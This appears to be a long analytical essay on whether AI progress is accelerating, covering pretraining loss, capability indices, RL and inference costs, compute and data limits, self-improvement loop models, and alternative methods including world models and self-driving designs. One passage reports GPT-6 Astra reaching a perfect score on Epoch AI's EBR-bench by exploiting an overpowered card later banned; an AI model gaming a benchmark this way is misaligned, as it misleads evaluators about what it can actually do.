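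Tokenization could also distort the curve. Software splits a text into tokens before the model predicts it, and loss is an average over those tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a file of 1,000 tokens add up to 900, an average of 0.90. If new software splits the same file into 950 larger tokens and the total stays at 900, the average rises to 0.947, even though the model predicts the file as well as before.

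OpenAI roughly doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, larger tokens. An uncorrected change would therefore have hidden some progress in 2024, making the stall look worse than it was, but it would not have caused the drop two years later.

### Why loss and task scores disagree

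A sevenfold acceleration in loss should also show up in other measures, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, METR's own combined measure, changed pace in early 2026. In 2024, by contrast, task scores rose faster while OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

Kaplan attributes what happened in 2024 to reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining loss is measured on the base model before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect abilities the model gains later. oaoage's *Anthropic's research* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives four OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

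| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same text-prediction loss but differ by 22 points on Epoch AI's scale, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

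RL explains how scores can rise without a fall in loss, but not why a steep fall in loss didn't make them rise faster. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a short note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarizes it, models differ both in how well their base predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output, such as long reasoning. The ECI and METR's index let models write as much as they need, so improving either ability can raise the scores. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of long output could have been the main source of gains in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining the main source in 2026.

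That account requires a large coincidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the two models in the table without trained reasoning, differ by 0.028 in loss and by 10 points in score. At that ratio, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would by itself add more than 50 points a year, whereas the ECI's frontier gains 14 to 17. The ratio comes from only two models, and GPT-4.5 may have scored higher partly for other reasons, but even a ratio half as large would imply a visible jump.

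So at least one link must have weakened. Lower loss on code may now bring less general ability than it did, as Ord's objection would predict. Gains from RL and longer reasoning may have shrunk just as pretraining recovered. Or the benchmarks may no longer capture the differences between very strong models, which would fit METR's trouble with its task suite. We can't tell from the public figures which of these explanations are right, and only the last would mean that ability is growing faster than the scores indicate.

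Ivanov used the same 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining, predicting each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best downloadable models gained, so about half of their progress would have continued if pretraining had stopped improving. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

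This estimate limits what either side can infer from a stall in pretraining. If pretraining loss flattens, progress should slow but not end while other methods still produce gains. Conversely, a company whose models' pretraining loss is falling quickly could still disappoint its users if its RL training has reached diminishing returns.

The individual companies' ECI scores give another reason for caution about acceleration. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the frontier by developer. The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose scores began to rise about twice as fast and soon set the frontier. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company doubled its own pace once, so the frontier is not moving at about four times its original pace, as it would be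 if each change had been a fresh acceleration of the whole field.

Like the sceptics of METR's assessment, nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's change to the company catching up on RL. That can explain the task scores, but it cannot explain why pretraining loss fell faster at both companies in 2026, because RL doesn't affect pretraining loss.

### Ruling out a plateau

A plateau in 2026 is unlikely, because several different measures would all have to be wrong. Both combined indices kept rising at the pace they had set since reasoning models arrived, and the two companies that disclosed their losses both made faster progress. WeirdML, the only metric in Epoch AI's study that did not speed up, had still risen at a constant rate. Some of the gains probably come from developers tuning their models to benchmarks and to code, which would inflate most of these figures at once. The poor results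 on METR's judgment tasks are consistent with such tuning, but it does not explain how models came to prove theorems that had no known proof.

The evidence on whether the faster pace will last is much weaker. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used up its backlog of improvements. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about five months at the 2026 rate, but more than three years at the rate METR fitted to the earlier period. The November model that METR left out of its fit already had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, which favours the faster rate, but one unreleased model cannot establish a trend.

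The curves also don't show how much compute each gain required. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 operations in training, often far less, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind them, according to Jiqizhixin. That suggests better methods produced a good part of Anthropic's recent progress. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI, so its steep drop could reflect a more efficient method, much more compute, or both.

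## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

If each gain takes more compute than the last, progress can stay steady only while developers keep adding larger amounts. They were still doing so in 2026, but the supply of chips was growing more slowly than the largest training runs had grown since 2020.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

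Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. If that continued and new capacity kept growing at its current rate, the largest run's share of new capacity would double every year, and a 1% share today would reach 100% in under seven years. Developers can raise their share for a while, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to frontier models. They can also shift compute from experiments to training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put only 10% of its 2024 research compute into final training runs.

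The fivefold trend may already have ended. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of that. Outsiders can't be sure the trend has ended, because developers have published little about training compute since 2024. But measured progress has not slowed, even if the largest runs have stopped growing so fast.

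Electricity is a more local constraint. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electric power has doubled every ten (*AI data centers*). The difference implies that each year's new sites do roughly 1.4 times as much computation per watt as the previous year's. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. If power kept doubling every ten months, a site of that size would grow to about 31 gigawatts in four years, roughly Great Britain's average electricity demand.

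Developers can spread their computing over many sites, but they need permission to build on them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Who pays

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Training is a large part of such budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on it in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses.

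These growth rates can't last long. Anthropic's current rate of about $40 billion a year would pass $2.5 trillion after three more years of fourfold growth. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. The largest cloud companies were expected to account for nearly $700 billion of the 2026 total, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI describes the natural expectation that growth will slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and then to 20% or 30%, as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms.

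How soon that happens depends partly on investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment still pays for much of their spending. If those investors lose confidence, compute could grow more slowly.

Investors' confidence weakened in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors had doubts about AI's financing and returns. Yet in mid-November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Companies order chips and plan data centres well ahead, so lower share prices would restrict the compute available in 2028 more than in 2027.

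### The stock of human text

Pretraining also needs data. According to the online reference work Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI has estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the text must therefore grow 2.2-fold. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years, around the beginning of 2028. Slower growth in compute would postpone the date.

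Developers can make some of their own data, as they already do in reinforcement learning (RL). They also train small models on text written by larger ones, which transfers ability from the larger model to the smaller. Using synthetic text to improve the best models is harder, because a model's output repeats its errors and leaves out unusual cases. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that quality collapsed when each generation of a model learned only from the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that keeping the original human data in the training data could prevent this.

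The AI100 panel considers good new data scarce, but Cunningham and colleagues cite opposing views on how serious the shortage is. One view is that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same text, so data need not run out. The other is that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better data. Filtering web text more carefully can help only once, but developers can keep building new tasks for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI's help. The shortage is therefore most serious for abilities that a program can't check, including much of what a driver needs to know about other people.

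### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning cost

If text limits pretraining, developers can put more compute into RL or into longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated how much compute each needs, starting from a chart OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. The chart plots scores on a mathematics competition against compute. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

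Ord's rule of thumb amounts to

r = i²

where r is the multiple of RL compute that gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by i. He then compares both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute, and earlier studies suggested that inference would need about 1,000 times as much for the same effect. RL would then need a million times as much.

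At first, developers could improve models by scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) without adding much to total training compute, because they used so little RL. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110. Once RL also uses 100, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this balance between RL and pretraining in July 2025. Ord calculates that a further million-fold increase in RL would take five years of the world's electricity.

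He therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump from RL, with later gains coming from longer reasoning. This adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning had already produced most of the gains from the early reasoning models. In one of his examples, the reasoning was about 30 times as long.

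Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at a third of the cost. At the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that the small models behind some of these savings may be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, which is a bigger problem for medical uses than for chatbots.

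Epoch AI also considers the evidence for Ord's 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slopes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), an improved method had more than twice the slope of a common one. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold. But that experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not hold at their scale.

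Later events weakened Ord's broader conclusion more than his arithmetic. He wrote in October 2025 that pretraining had stalled and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply a few months later. The high cost of RL matters less while pretraining is still improving.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

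AI that improves itself could in principle make up for slower growth in compute and data. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that it is close to doing so. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but argues that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam starts by observing that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had led him to expect. Using more AI also brought only modest gains in useful work. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Training and reasoning both have steep diminishing returns, so a steady pace of progress takes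 exponentially more resources. Ideas also become harder to find, and developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. Automating all of the research would not remove these diminishing returns.

The model he links to is the one by Cunningham and colleagues. Its simplest form multiplies three quantities:

loop strength = r × u × c

Here r is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The response of ability to efficiency, c, is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last quantity, u, is the proportional increase in research effort that one more ECI point brings. The loop sustains itself if the product of r, c and u exceeds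 1, so u has to be above about 0.15 (1/6.5), which means each additional point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. If that gain accompanied a rise of 16 ECI points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, it comes to about 9% a point. The loop strength is then about 0.56, so less than a doubling would make the loop self-sustaining. With the other values unchanged, the loop would fall short by a factor of 5 to 10 only if AI had raised total research effort just 1.3 to 1.6 times. Naam's conclusion therefore depends heavily on discounting the engineers' estimate. There are good reasons to discount it, since people tend to overstate such gains and labour is only one part of research, but how much to discount it is a matter of judgment.

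The other values are just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure would double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% the engineers' answers imply. But OpenAI's use of compute for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. Writing for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and describe it as a first draft.

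An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Early coding agents helped researchers little, so most of the gain probably came in the last few points. If productivity doubled over the last four points, for example, u would be about 17% and the loop would already sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising. Naam wrote before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and says he will revise his conclusion as the data change.

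One could also object that his case for diminishing returns compares the wrong quantities. Tokens are a cheap input, and the number of experiments is a poor measure of research because it ignores their quality. That number may also reflect the supply of chips more than the usefulness of the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that compute is a limit on progress and that agents also took over much of the troubleshooting that researchers used to ask colleagues to help with. But OpenAI's available compute had also grown, so even the 1.6-fold increase may not be entirely due to AI.

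Whether progress looks disappointing also depends on the scale used for ability. On the ECI, gaining 14 points a year takes a more than eightfold annual increase in effective compute, which looks like a poor return. On METR's scale, the same steady progress appears as time horizons that keep doubling. Neither scale measures what the progress is worth. This weakens the inference from exponential inputs to disappointing results, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the loop, because the loop's calculated strength is the same whichever scale researchers use.

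Even a self-sustaining loop might last only briefly. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to almost nothing would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt. They think an acceleration limited to software, mathematics and other easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one.

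In a follow-up, Naam asks whether huge numbers of agents working in parallel could overcome these limits. He finds that extra agents mostly help solve many problems faster, and help much less with harder ones. The economist Noah Smith, who published the post, mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction: many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

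Training time sets another limit. Ord's essay for Forethought, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that ability can't become infinite in a finite time if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the rounds have to keep getting shorter.

### How far a compute slowdown would slow AI

If the loop can't take over, slower growth in compute should mean slower progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated by how much. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and researchers improve A by running experiments with compute E:

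Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. If compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency soon becomes proportional to that of compute. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons.

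These rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving fivefold growth gives 2.2-fold growth (√5 ≈ 2.2). Horizons that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen. Going from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) would require 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Horizons rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. The researchers call this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

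The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after compute growth slows. When the researchers allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

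The forecast dates are already out of date, because horizons grew faster in 2026 than the trend behind the forecast. The proportional rule also makes the strong assumption that compute limits algorithmic progress and labour does not. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that version leaves out AI researchers, whose labour can grow much faster than a company's staff. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute suggests that AI labour does matter. The estimated delays are therefore more plausible if a shortage of chips soon limits how much AI can help with research.

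Progress would continue even in that scenario. If research compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the rule implies that horizons would grow at about 57% of their former rate (ln 2.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.57). A horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every seven, the same pace METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

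## What methods might follow today's

Slower growth in compute would matter less if researchers found a method that learned more from each unit of compute. Several candidates have serious backing: learned world models, learning from experience, combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and smaller models that reason for longer. Self-driving car companies face a similar choice about how to build their driving software, and they disagree about it.

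### Learned world models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The French data protection authority, CNIL, explains in *From language models to world models* that the term covers several projects. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li pursues what she calls spatial intelligence, and her company World Labs generates scenes that users can explore. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants models that can predict possible futures and choose between them.

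LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025, regards large language models as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He has long complained that text omits most of what people know about the physical world. He argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice because she already understands how objects move.

His proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns an observation x, such as a camera image, into a compact description z. A predictor P then estimates the next description from the current one and an action a:

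z(t) = E(x(t))

z(t+1) ≈ P(z(t), a(t))

To plan, the system tests sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded goal. Because it predicts descriptions instead of images, it can ignore details such as the fluttering of leaves, which is unpredictable and irrelevant to driving.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this on robot arms. Researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that weren't in the training data, it picked up and moved objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is far too long for a car in traffic.

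*H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several predictors to reduce the compute that planning requires. The higher predictors cover longer time spans and keep only the features that change slowly enough to predict. The stack planned better than a single level and used less compute. It also produced more accurate plans on recordings of real robots, but it has not yet controlled a real robot.

There is also evidence that the approach needs less data. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) reports a text model with 109 million parameters whose internal descriptions matched those of image models better than those of any language model tested, up to 72 billion parameters. Its training method needed 42 times fewer examples than next-word prediction to reach the same match. However, a good match doesn't mean the model can do anything useful with its descriptions.

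A harder problem is that a planner can choose a bad plan because its world model overrates it. Suppose the model scores 99% of plans correctly and the planner compares 1,000 of them. If one of the ten wrongly scored plans gets the highest score, the planner will choose it. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) is about this gap between accurate prediction and good decisions, which resembles the gap between open-loop and closed-loop driving tests. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that current models of LeCun's kind remain brittle.

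Investors are willing to wait for results from LeCun's Paris start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). It raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* lists robotaxis among the intended uses of AMI's technology. In September 2026 an AMI executive said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

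### Learning from experience

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what a user tells it during a task, but it doesn't become permanently better at the job. Continual learning would let a system keep improving as it works.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers this the central missing ability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argue that human data will soon limit progress, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize far worse than people do. He imagined releasing a system that, like a bright, eager student, would learn each job by doing it. He thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

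Simply continuing to train a network doesn't work well. New learning can overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image-sorting tasks, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. They addressed this by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units.

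Developers have so far relied mostly on notes. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an experimental feature that keeps the model's notes when a long task outgrows its working memory and lets the model search the earlier material. This preserves experience within a task without changing the network.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a test of this kind of learning, EBR-bench, in July. Models repeatedly play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known wilderness game, and Epoch AI scores them on 21 objectives. They can take notes, and only the last fifth of their playthroughs count towards the score. Across 30 playthroughs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve and stayed far below an experienced human's score of 20.

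Much of the models' trouble came from poor basic tactics. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, so they had fewer than eight rounds. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

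The July result was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning as

learning score = best of 2 games after 8 practice games − best of 2 games without practice

In July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip much of the game.

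An outside auditor, Generality Labs, argued that the set-up handled notes and memory poorly and might understate what models can learn. But extending the run to 18 playthroughs added little. Agents can now learn something from practice, but there is no sign yet that they keep improving for as long as they practise.

Experience can also provide data for the next round of training. Doubao (2026), from ByteDance, argues that written records leave out the trial and error behind expert work, so no fixed body of text is enough. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the start-up Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had found for itself, and that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of command-line computer tasks that the company had kept out of training. That supports Sutton's direction, but failed experiments at a computer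 terminal do almost no harm, unlike failed experiments on a road.

### Combining networks with symbols

Symbolic programs manipulate explicit statements according to fixed rules, and they extrapolate perfectly within those rules. A calculator, for example, can add two numbers that nobody has added before. Marcus has long wanted to combine symbolic programs with neural networks to fix the networks' failures outside their training data, which he described in 2018.

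Mathematics provided early support for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry used a language model to suggest extra points and lines for a diagram, and a symbolic program to work out what followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But the next year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Those results count against the claim that networks need a built-in symbolic reasoner.

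Marcus replied in July 2025 that the best models already succeed partly by writing and running code, which is symbolic. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a newer example. While playing unfamiliar games, Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make. If such work counts as neural-symbolic, the approach has already succeeded, though the network learned to produce the symbols itself. If the term applies only when engineers build in the symbolic structure, the case for the approach is weaker than it was in 2018.

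The approach is more attractive in a car, where a fixed rule can limit what the network may do. Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed such a rule for following distance in 2017:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 39 metres.

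Engineers can prove that a car obeying this rule won't hit the one in front, provided the assumptions hold, but not that the network has detected that car. A symbolic layer can therefore remove some planning errors, but it does little to reduce the perception errors that produce much of the long tail.

### Smaller models that reason for longer

The path that the AI100 panel expects is the least radical candidate, because it keeps today's networks and tries to cure their cost.

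*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a redesigned eight-billion-parameter model that matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on about a fifteenth of the training budget. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026), researchers trained another model of that size to speed up programs for graphics chips. They first trained it on examples from a compiler's search for faster code, then rewarded it according to how its own programs ran. When asked to improve an existing program, it produced a correct version at least twice as fast 59% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-6 Astra.

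That model also learns from experience and relies on a symbolic program to check its output, so it combines three of the candidate methods. It has an advantage on only one task, which has an exact test of success. A driving company could use a small specialized model for a similarly narrow job, but it would still need a way to check the result.

A model can also reason longer without writing more words. In a looped network, data passes through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters whose results improved with more loops, up to the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model would use. According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra is "lightly looped", which would mean the technique has reached a leading commercial model. Looping suits a car's limited memory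 because it adds no parameters, but each loop takes time.

### The same choice in driving

Traditional self-driving systems use separate modules. One identifies objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Another predicts where the objects will go, and a third plans a path. A detailed map provides advance information about the road. Engineers can test each module and add rules between them, but information that one module discards never reaches the next.

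Aurora's driverless trucks use a similar design. A learned component proposes and ranks possible paths, and fixed rules exclude unacceptable ones. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. By October it reported more than 100,000 driverless miles and no collision that it attributed to the system, though an observer sat in the cab for most of that time at the truck maker's request. That distance is too short to judge much about the risk of rare, severe crashes.

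An end-to-end system trains one network to go from sensor data to a path or to the controls. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued in October 2025 that many driving decisions, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, are too subtle to write as rules. Tesla's network relies on cameras, but end-to-end systems can also use lidar. *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses both, scored 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a test that rates short planned paths for safety, progress and comfort. Human drivers score about 95. Other traffic in the test doesn't react to the car, so the result is weak evidence of how mistakes build up over a longer drive.

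A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to produce driving actions. Supporters hope that general knowledge from the internet will help with situations missing from the driving data, as Patel argued to Karpathy. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation before planning a path. On difficult cases, its plans were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that planned without explaining. It ran in a test car with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car on a motorway travels about three metres. This partly answers the worry that reasoning is too slow for driving, but only for brief reasoning.

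The explanation can also mislead if it doesn't match what the car does. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the model's explanations match its actions, and reported that agreement improved by 37%. The car could still give a sensible reason for a bad manoeuvre.

Driving companies mostly use world models as simulators. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road, but the company published no measure of how well driving in these scenes predicts driving on real streets. At comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance product, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network inside a learned simulator and then used the network in the product. Naumann and colleagues suggested this kind of training as one remedy for covariate shift.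 An attentive human still supervises the product, so the result is better evidence for the training method than for driverless use.

These designs are converging. In December 2025 Waymo described a system that is trained end to end but still identifies objects and roads explicitly. It combines several types of sensor, uses a vision-language model in unusual situations and has a separate layer that checks the planned path. Waymo, the commercial leader, may therefore replace today's methods one component at a time, which would make it hard to date the change even in hindsight.

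### How far anyone can foresee a new method

The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is the best recent test of whether people can predict such a change. The main ideas were public well before then. In 2021 Andy Jones showed that programs playing the board game Hex could make up for less training compute by using more compute during play. The following year, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

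When Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs, joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote that he wanted to bring to general models the large gains that game programs made by thinking longer. He said answers might become a thousand times slower and more expensive. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that letting models think for much longer would be a major source of progress. Both had worked at OpenAI, which got its first convincing results with this approach in mid-2023.

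Outsiders had much less idea how much the method would achieve. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts on average put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and a group of forecasters with proven records put it at 2.3%. Reasoning models reached that standard in July 2025.

The method behind reasoning models also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. The papers that led to it are easy to identify now, but researchers in those years also had high hopes for capsule networks, which were meant to recognize objects from any angle and never replaced the standard designs. A forecaster in 2022 could have listed the right idea among several without knowing which would succeed.

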